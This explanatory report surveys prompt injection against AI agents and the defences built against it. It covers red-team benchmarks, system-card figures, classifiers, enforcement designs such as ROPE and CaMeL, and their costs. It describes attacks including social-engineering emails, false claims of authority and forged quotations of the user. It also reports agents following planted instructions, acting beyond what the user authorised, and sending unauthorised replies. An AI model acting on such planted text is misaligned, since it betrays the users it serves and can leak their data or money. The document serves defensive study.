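Most harms that get past monitors and approvers begin with a model following a planted instruction, which it does in some share *f* of attempts. Developers' published estimates of *f* depend heavily on the attacker. For Claude Opus 5, they range from about 0.2% to 91%.

### How developers make models more resistant

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't teach it to follow instructions from a user but ignore those in an email. Developers teach that distinction in later training. To teach the ranking of sources that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, a developer writes practice conversations in which sources conflict. For example, the user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to reveal a password. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the instruction. With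 enough examples, the model tends to apply the ranking to new conflicts, but this isn't guaranteed.

Meta's SecAlign models learn from pairs of answers to the same input, which contains an injected instruction. One answer does what the user asked, and the other follows the injected instruction. The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second.

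Both methods need many attacks, and developers increasingly use models to write them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against another. A developer can run such an attacker against an agent, then retrain the agent on every injection that worked.

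Training a model on a larger collection of attacks does not always make it more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November experiment in which a team from the University of Waterloo and two other universities ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy in 11 (27.5%).

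The researchers suspect that the attack tools produce repetitive attacks. For instance, if a tool finds that the agent obeys when told its user's task is already done, it may reword that claim for every other task. Both tools are supposed to vary their attacks, but RL-Hammer could pass its variety check by changing capitalization. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few tricks.

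A gap of eight tasks could be partly luck, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size. The experiment shows only that the number of attacks is a poor measure of how much a developer has covered, not that adding attacks to a given collection makes an agent worse.

The same researchers built a system called PIPETTE, which gives the attacking model an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95% against 61.86%),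 so it had not simply learned to abandon tasks whenever a text looked suspicious.

Developers can also mark untrusted text to show the model where it begins and ends. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's version, *spotlighting*. One form inserts a special character between the words of an outside text, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions written that way. Marking needs no retraining, but it still depends on the model to comply. Liu and colleagues also told their models to distrust the documents, but one model nearly always added the attacker's marker.

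### Classifiers attached to the model

Many products add a classifier, which Anthropic calls a *probe*, to scan incoming text for planted instructions. The first check in Claude Code's auto mode is one example. A probe is not part of the model's own resistance, but developers often report the two together, so readers have to check which one a figure describes.

Classifiers can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In browser tests on its 2025 models, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 13.8% of the time with no safeguards, 10.7% with the original safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards. In these tests, upgrading the old model's safeguards helped more than switching to the new model without any.

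Meta provides its classifier, Prompt Guard 2, separately from its models. VentureBeat reports that combining it with a second component that audits the agent's behaviour cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. But AgentDojo's attacks are public and fairly old, and Prompt Guard 2 did much worse on a different kind of attack, described below.

### Figures from the system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, covers coding, computer use (controlling a computer through its screen) and browsing. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, whose November card Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

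| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
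| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding and computer-use tests used probes as safeguards. The browser test used auto mode, which adds the automated approver described earlier.

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it later used for scoring. Anthropic calls the stronger version a highly permissive test, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and can't practise on it 200 times. The 56.87% is therefore more a stress-test result than a prediction of what would happen in real attacks.

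The coding figures combine results from Fable 5.1 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate classifier screens for dangerous cybersecurity requests and routes them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests with the older attacker and about 64% with the stronger one. Every successful attack with the stronger attacker was against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking.

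That does not make Fable 5.1 immune, because the classifier chose which requests to hand over, and the ones Fable 5.1 answered may have contained weaker attacks. Which model answers matters little to users, since the product includes the handover. A safeguard against misuse for hacking had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

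Opus 5's measured attack success rate rose sharply when the attacker changed. In July, Anthropic's card for the model gave a rate of 0.56% for coding without probes. In September, the rate with the older attacker was 2.68%, probably in large part because Opus 4.8 now answered 57% of the requests. With the stronger attacker, the rate was 90.93%, and this time some of the successful attacks were against Opus 5 itself. Probes reduced the rate to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5, an older and smaller model, had a much lower rate without probes, 19.47%.

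### Comparing Claude, GPT and Gemini

The best comparison across companies is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several model developers. Its attacks come from public competitions and were selected because they worked on many models. The September edition has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without probes and, as Anthropic understands it, tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards.

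Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5.1, published these results, but an outside company ran the tests. Its report excludes the models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because many of those attacks were specific to one model.

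The July edition was smaller, with 28 scenarios, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Opus 5's 15-attempt rate was 2.0% in the July edition and 4.8% in the September edition, which had more attacks.

OpenAI's own tests gave somewhat different results. TechRepublic reports that indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, while direct injections, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. For the later GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 97.13% robustness against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection, which implies failure rates of 2.87% and 0.01%. These figures are averages over attempts in OpenAI's test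 environments, so they are comparable to one-attempt rates, not to rates over 15 attempts.

OpenAI's indirect tests and Gray Swan's benchmark rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's tests, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%. On Gray Swan's benchmark they did much worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts, against Sol's 20.0%. For a company choosing between these models, the most useful test is the one whose tasks and attacks most resemble the ones it expects.

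There is less evidence on Gemini 4. PromptArmor, the company that demonstrated the Claude Cowork attack, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of long office tasks is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to advertise such a success. If the claim is right, the model resists the attacks in most existing tests, but attacks can still succeed in a benchmark designed to resemble real office work.

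### What the 0% browser figure measured

In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. That figure, from the Opus 5 system card, is the result with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. With extended thinking also off, they succeeded in 4.30% of attempts and in 15 scenarios.

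The test ran Opus 5 inside Claude Cowork, using attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. Anthropic chose environments in which the model was certain to see the attack, on a screenshot or in the text of a page, and kept all of these environments out of training. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the injected action had taken place.

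With auto mode, an attack had to get past the probes, persuade the model and then get the model's action past a second classifier. Opus 5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists on its own. Claude Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, but it was hijacked in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards.

Zero successes also don't rule out some remaining risk. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browsing tasks, the true share of breakable tasks could still be about 2%. The attacks may also have been easier to resist than a new attacker's. In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 110 environments and explained that the attacks had come from testing Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. The September card describes attackers refining their attacks in the coding and computer-use tests, but not in this one. If the July attacks had the same origin, the result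 shows that attacks found on an old model didn't carry over to the new product, but not what red-teamers could do with a week to work on auto mode itself.

### Why one-attempt rates mislead

A planted instruction costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

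P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

because all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that falls for 1% of attacks sounds safe, but the formula gives the attacker a 9.6% chance within ten attempts, 63.4% within 100 and 99.3% within 500. Cutting *p* to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

The formula often overstates the danger, however. The following table compares its predictions with measured rates, including two for older Claude models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat:

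| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the July computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5% per attempt. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. The formula would have predicted successes in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Whenever *p* differs between scenarios like this, putting the average *p* into the formula gives too high an answer, because extra attempts don't help in scenarios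 where the attack never works.

If all fifteen successful injections occur in one task, a developer could remove that task, or a tool it uses, from the agent. Fifteen spread across every task would be hard to prevent without better training. System cards that report only the share of attempts that succeed don't show this difference, so the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is often more informative.

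The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Revising each attempt after seeing the last one fail raises *p*. Shade's additional training raised its success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same coding scenarios.

If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 assistants and *p* is 0.1%, he can expect one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But many of those assistants run the same model and may react alike, so most campaigns could have no successes and a few could have dozens. Repeated attempts make detection more likely, as Anthropic points out, which limits how many times an attacker can try against a single victim. Detection is less of a risk for an attacker who spreads the attempts across thousands of mailboxes.

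### Attacks that resemble social engineering

Early injections told the model to ignore its instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says that the most effective real-world attacks now look more like social engineering. The attacker deceives the model with a plausible reason to act, as a fraudster would deceive an employee.

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It follows up on "restructuring materials" from a supposed meeting and lists ordinary tasks, such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team. One of the tasks is to find an employee's name and address. The email then says the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit the details to a "compliance validation system" at an address the attacker supplies.

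In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. The close match between the request and the attack must have helped. A user who asked only for a list of unread messages would have given the model less reason to submit anything. But people do make broad requests like this, and an attacker who knows a company is hiring could guess one.

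OpenAI says that in most of the cases it knows of, attempts to make ChatGPT send secrets from a conversation to a third party fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. This is good evidence that training stops many real attacks, not only those in benchmarks. However, OpenAI gives no rate, and its known cases exclude thefts that nobody noticed. For attacks that get past this training, ChatGPT has a check outside the model that detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent out, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to approve it.

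OpenAI is sceptical of classifiers placed between the agent and the outside world. To identify the restructuring email as an attack, a classifier has to detect that the email's claims are false, often without the context needed to do so. The company expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but adds that using one isn't always feasible or affordable.

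### False claims of authority

Two experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian from May 2026 support OpenAI's doubts about classifiers and raise doubts about training. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails, and the two emails in each pair were identical except for one clause. In one example, a colleague in the contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version says company policy has already authorised the reader's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine.

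They then ran two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on the 8,400 emails and measured how well each could pick out the ones that claimed authority. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen email that claims authority higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

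The test was difficult for the classifiers because Meta trained them to find phrases like "ignore all instructions", and the emails contained none. An email's claim of authority may also be true, or harmless if the user has asked for replies, and a classifier can't determine this from the email alone. But a classifier used in an office would have to work under the same conditions. Prompt Guard 2 is also the classifier in the combination that cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks to 1.75%, so a good result on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how well a classifier detects false claims.

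For the experiment on training, the researchers gave two models the emails and a tool for sending replies. One was Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was SecAlign 70B, the version of it that Meta trained to resist injection. The system prompt allowed the model to act when the user had authorised it or when the request fitted a policy the model could verify. In one condition the user asked only for a summary, so the model should never have sent a reply. In the other the user asked for replies. The models sent a reply in these shares of cases:

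| What the user asked for | Does the email claim authority? | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | No | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Yes | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies | No | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | Yes | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply 88.2% of the time when the user wanted only a summary and the email claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the model without the extra training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught SecAlign to suppress reactions to the usual wording of attacks, or was based on the assumption that outside text should never lead to any action. That assumption conflicts with a system prompt that sometimes permits action.

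The false claim raised the rate by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign, and both models sent replies very often without it. The main failure was that neither model kept to what the user had asked for. An unwanted acknowledgement is a minor harm, and a model might be more careful with a payment. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so 88.2% is not an estimate for Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Sol. The result is a warning that training against one form of attack can make a model worse at a related judgement.

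A further test used 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. The models had to summarise emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, so both withstood the familiar form of the attack. But Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign flagged 54.6%. If Maya's assistant silently ignores an attack, her report is safe, but nobody learns that someone is targeting the company.

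### Attacks built around the context

The same study included the email assistant that fell for fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks but 96.7% of revised ones. The revisions followed philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called *contextual integrity*. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it may be shared.

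Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the five details to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about each one, for example by claiming that the request comes from the user's manager or that the person concerned has agreed to it. An automated attack repeatedly adjusted these details until the forbidden action looked appropriate to the assistant. Older attack tools keep the situation fixed and vary the wording, which may be why a model can do well against them and still fail against this attack.

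The 96.7% rate is for one assistant facing an attacker who could keep revising, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary malicious email. But these attacks need no odd strings of characters or knowledge of the model's internals, so a patient fraudster could write them by hand.

The study also found that agents can fail even when a message makes no false claim. When one message contained two requests and the user had authorised only one, agents treated both as authorised in up to 65% of cases. For example, an agent with permission to confirm a meeting might also send the attendee list that the same message asks for. Training a model to disregard instructions from outsiders would not necessarily prevent this, since the model is supposed to act on part of the message.

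More information about the user seems to help agents resist injected instructions. Agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their task when they had no record of earlier dealings from which to infer what the user normally allows. An assistant that has handled Maya's supplier mail for a year might have records showing that Northgate has never changed its bank details by email. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that a long memory gives the attacker another target. An attacker might plant a few harmless-looking messages early on to change what the assistant treats as normal, then make the real request months later.

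## Tasks that force the enforcement layer to rely on a model's judgement

Even well-trained models sometimes follow planted instructions, so the safest enforcement would not rely on a model's judgement at all. ROPE's verifier and CaMeL's fixed plans come close to this. They work well when the user's request, or a source that attackers can't write to, determines what the agent should do. But people also ask agents to pay a bill or do what an email says, and then the agent has to take the value or step it needs from text that an attacker could have written.

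### An electricity bill that ROPE refuses to pay

Ma and colleagues describe a failure that involved no attack. A user asks the agent to get his electricity bill from the company's website and pay it, following the payment instructions in the bill. The agent looks up his account details in a file, submits his email address on the site and downloads the bill. It then proposes a payment of 1,810 to the account number printed on the bill, but ROPE blocks it.

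The user named the website, but the account number appears only in the downloaded bill, and ROPE accepts no payee from a downloaded document. It therefore refuses the payment, as it would if an attacker had replaced the number.

The user could type the number into his request, but he would have to open the bill to find it, which is much of the work. If he had paid the company before, a rule could allow the number to be taken from his payment history. That rule wouldn't cover first payments or changes of account, which are good opportunities for fraud.

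Across both benchmarks, Ma and colleagues ran ROPE 411 times on ordinary tasks without an attack, and the agent failed 215 times. ROPE refused a call in only 96 of those failures. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written, as in the electricity case. In ten, the agent reworded a value that the verifier checked for an exact match, such as the title of an event. In the other three, the router chose too strict a rule.

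This problem affected 83 of the 411 runs, or about a fifth. The runs repeat 117 tasks on several models, so some of the 83 involve the same task, and some of the affected runs might have failed without ROPE too. Still, it was by far the most common reason for a harmful refusal.

The seven attacks that got an attacker's value past ROPE also involved requests of this kind. In those cases the policy accepted any value, whereas in the electricity case it accepted no value from the bill. Ma and colleagues say that telling genuine values from false ones here would require inferring what the user intended, which puts a language model back into the enforcement.

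ROPE can handle many requests that don't specify a value, if the value comes from a source it can authenticate, such as Lily's email. On AgentDyn tasks of this type, the agent completed 44.2% with ROPE and 24.2% with DRIFT, averaged over four models.

### What fixed plans cost

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks in the ROPE tests. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports the same result with all four models in its main comparison. It attributes this to CaMeL's fixed program, because every task requires the agent to adapt to something it finds along the way. For example, a website may ask for a one-time code that has just arrived in the user's inbox.

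A lack of policies may also help explain the zero. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools. A company that wrote those policies might get some tasks done, but the policies wouldn't let CaMeL change its plan.

Less rigid systems also greatly reduced task completion. With GPT-4o as its model, the agent completed 53.3% of tasks without a defence, 30.0% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. It completed 8.3% with a filter that chose the permitted tools at the start, because the filter removed tools that seemed unnecessary based on the request but turned out to be essential.

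These figures probably overstate how often tasks would fail in an office. The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which counted as a failure, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. With a person available to answer, some of the failures would have been short delays.

The version of CaMeL for computer use did better, but the headline figure of 57% is generous. Foerster and colleagues took the 109 OSWorld tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in one attempt and gave the protected agent up to five attempts at each. It solved 62 (57%) at least once, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user would need a way to recognise the successful one and undo the effects of the others.

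How many tasks an agent can still complete under enforcement depends heavily on the model that writes the plan. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planning models on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts and the two weakest solved four each. Better planners should therefore let agents complete more tasks, as they seem to have done in the tests of CaMeL on industrial maintenance.

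However, even an excellent planner can't reliably predict what is on a page it hasn't seen. In one OSWorld task, the user wants the natural products database on a site about medicines. The link is several menus deep, and none of the titles in the site's search results mentions it. A person would find it by browsing the site. A planner that can't see the screen has to guess the route in advance and write a fallback for each wrong guess. Foerster and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is this dependence on unseen data.

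### Why AgentDojo hides the cost

CaMeL appears to lose much less usefulness on AgentDojo, where the agent can plan its steps in advance for most tasks. Li and colleagues counted only six exceptions among the 97 tasks. They give the example of a request to pay the bill in a named file. Before opening the file, the agent can predict that it will have to read it and send the money. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan loses little usefulness on such a task, and it blocks any attack that needs an extra step.

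AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties. Real websites have many, such as a request to log in before paying, and every AgentDyn task includes at least one. This difference matters most for classifiers that discard outside text containing instructions. GPT-4o completed no AgentDyn tasks with one such classifier, from the company ProtectAI.

AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. The benchmark is small, however, and Li and colleagues admit that its attacks are weak against the latest models, so it is better evidence of how much legitimate work a defence prevents than of how many attacks it stops.

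Training a model to resist injection didn't reduce task completion in these tests. SecAlign 70B, a Meta model trained this way, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. The Llama model it is based on completed only 10.0%, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded. That comparison probably understates how much the training improved security, since an agent that can barely use its tools will also fail at many of the attacker's tasks. DRIFT with GPT-4o let through only 0.8% of attacks, so a company choosing SecAlign alone would get more work done but face about ten times the rate of successful attacks.

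### Letting a model decide, but showing it very little

In a March 2026 position paper, Xiang and colleagues argue that an agent doing open-ended work must be able to change both its plan and its policy during the task. They imagine asking an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing system and plot the trend. The system returns a message that a new address has replaced the one the agent is using. A useful agent would look up the new address and carry on, but an agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call. The planner could write a branch for this error, but not for every error, and an attacker may be able to choose which branch runs.

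A policy fixed in advance can be both too strict and too loose. Xiang and colleagues criticise a CaMeL policy that requires the recipient of a payment to come from the user. The policy blocks a request to pay the bill from a particular sender, because the payee's name comes from the email or the attached invoice. It also doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online, and a planted instruction could make it pay Joe far too much.

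If outside text can change the policy, though, an attacker can try to change it too, so the system has to check whether each change serves the user's task. Xiang and colleagues doubt that fixed rules can always do this. A rule can reject an address that is not on a list, but it can't determine whether the new billing address is a sensible replacement or a risky new source of data. They conclude that a model has to make some security decisions, and that the system should strictly limit what this model sees and decides.

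In the billing example, the model acting as judge would not read the error page. It would see a short structured record with the task, the current plan and the proposed change, and would decide only whether to accept the change. Xiang and colleagues suggest two other ways to narrow a model's role:

- The agent's model states each outside instruction it intends to follow. Software traces where the wording came from, then blocks the instruction, asks the user, or passes a structured version to a judge.
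- A model writes a small program to check what comes back from a tool. If the user wants Acme's fourth-quarter revenue, the program accepts only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignores any paragraphs on the page.

A judge that reads only a short record isn't exposed to pages of persuasive text, and developers can train and test it on one kind of question. But some of the record still comes from outside. An attacker who can write the error message can supply a plausible replacement address, just as one who controls Acme's table can supply a false number. The judge then has to notice that the value is wrong, which is a different skill from ignoring a command, and it may not have the evidence to do so.

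The model that reads the error page also needs to resist planted instructions, because it proposes the changes. The more often an attacker can hijack it, the more malicious proposals the judge has to catch. Xiang and colleagues accept that a design with a model in it can't offer a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make low-effort attacks unlikely to succeed and ensure that other attacks take a lot of effort. They don't test the designs in their paper, so it's unknown how much more effort an attacker would need.

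### How much to show the judge

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is an example of a judge with narrow input. It doesn't receive tool outputs, so it can't check where a value came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep planted text away from the classifier.

More context doesn't always improve a judge's decisions. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the tool outputs, the classifier got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. It missed the fewest cases when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests models as judges of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, describes a similar trade-off, in which seeing the history gives a judge better information but exposes it to more text from attackers.

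Some extra information avoids this trade-off because it doesn't come from text an outsider wrote. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks, including ones Apollo had held back, fell from 12% to 7%. This supports using structured input, although a classifier that misses 7% of attacks is still much weaker than a rule that blocks every payment to an unknown account.

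### Mistakes by a judge that attackers can't reach

ROPE's router has even safer input than the judge that Xiang and colleagues propose, since no planted text reaches it. It can still misunderstand what the user wants. Ma and colleagues measured the effect by trying four models as the router and comparing them with three fixed policies that needed no router. The agent's own model was GPT-4o-mini throughout, and the attacks were the fixed ones from AgentDyn:

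| How ROPE sets its rules | Clean utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Default rules, never changed | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Any value the agent has found is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| Router: Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Router: one of three cheaper models | 20.0–23.3% | 1.6–5.8% |
| Cheaper router that can't loosen a default | 15.0–18.3% | 0.0% |

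With a good router, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did when ROPE accepted any value, and almost no attacks succeeded. The cheaper models did worse on both measures. Over the 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two rules from their defaults, while GPT-4o-mini loosened 16, gpt-oss-20b 17 and Gemini 3 Flash 67. Gemini 3 Flash also let through the most attacks, at 5.8%.

The last row shows the effect of a fixed floor, under which ROPE ignores any change that would make a rule looser than its default. The floor stopped every attack, but the agent completed about three fewer of the 60 tasks. The floor also blocks legitimate exceptions, such as the looser rule a user needs if they want the agent to take a payee from a bill.

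The agent also did slightly worse with the cheaper routers than with no router. With the default rules alone, it completed 25.0% of tasks and no attack succeeded. The gap in utility is only a few tasks and could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to add a cheap router.

No planted text reached the routers, so training them to ignore planted instructions would not have prevented these mistakes. The routers needed to interpret the request more accurately. The agent's own resistance still mattered, because a rule that is too loose causes harm only if the agent then proposes the attacker's value.

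### An argument that some errors are unavoidable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use the refund email that claims the department head's approval in arguing that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can also offer a false reason to act. In another of their examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming the meeting serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could write the same sentence when it is false.

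They call this argument informal, but an appendix proves a limited version of it. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which an action is appropriate, and *w*⁻ an attack in which the same action is inappropriate. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same things in both, including its memory and the results of any checks. Let *p* be the probability that it acts on those observations. It wrongly refuses in *w*⁺ with probability 1 − *p*, and wrongly acts in *w*⁻ with probability *p*. The two error rates therefore satisfy

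*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

and at least one of them must be 50% or more. Acting at random doesn't help, because it only moves errors from one situation to the other.

The proof is simple and clearly correct. It applies to a model's judgement as much as to a monitor's rules, so even a perfectly resistant model would face the same limit. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can check and what the attacker can control.

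The proof also treats both errors alike, while in practice one is often much worse. Let *q* be the share of apparently genuine bills that are forged, *B* the benefit of having a genuine one paid automatically, and *L* the loss from paying a forged one. Paying is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *L*

If automatic payment saves the user £2 worth of effort and a forged bill costs £200, paying makes sense only if fewer than about 1% of such bills are forged. For a large payment, always refusing may be sensible. Refusing to confirm meetings would be harder to justify, since a wrong confirmation usually does little harm.

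### Testing the argument on real agents

The same paper's experiments give mixed support to the idea that these errors are unavoidable. The strongest result is the adaptive attack that succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that it most often forged an earlier message from the user, quoted below the attacker's own text, saying that the assistant could reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified a plain email with a false claim of permission as a prompt injection, but treated the claim as the user's own instruction when it appeared in a forged quotation. Emails written to attack this model also worked unchanged on Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%) and GPT-5.4 (63.3%).

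This serious weakness is avoidable. If the user had really written the message, a copy should be in the user's sent mail, where an outsider can't put one. The assistant in the experiment couldn't look there, but a better-equipped agent could. Alternatively, software could label all text in an incoming email as the sender's, even text presented as a quote from someone else. The high success rate therefore shows how badly agents handle forged evidence, but we can infer little from it about how often no evidence could settle the question.

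In their test of messages with two requests, only one of them authorised, the user could easily remove the ambiguity. The unauthorised request was to write to somebody outside the company, which GPT-5.2 did in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Once the user has stated this rule, a monitor can enforce it by checking the recipient's address, which would eliminate the remaining 12%.

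### What verified identity and outside evidence can settle

Verification works best when it is obvious who has the authority to confirm a claim. The refund agent could check the expenses system for the approval, or require a message from the department head's authenticated account. If the electricity company signed its account number, or supplied it through a connection that keeps protected fields separate from other text, ROPE could accept it and pay the bill. But every other supplier whose bills the agent pays would have to do the same.

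A verified sender can still be wrong or dishonest. The company can use its own records to catch a supplier that asks for more than it is owed, but not to confirm that a client is about to leave. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue more generally that each kind of verification covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. That is a good reason to expect the problem to persist, though an agent that handles only invoices will face a much narrower range of claims than one that runs a whole inbox.

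Some questions can only be answered by the user, even when everybody is honest. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails. One person may mean messages with a deadline in the next day, and another those with a particular label. Even a perfect model couldn't know which without asking. They suggest that the agent ask such questions early and remember the answers, as a new human assistant would, so that it interrupts the user less over time.

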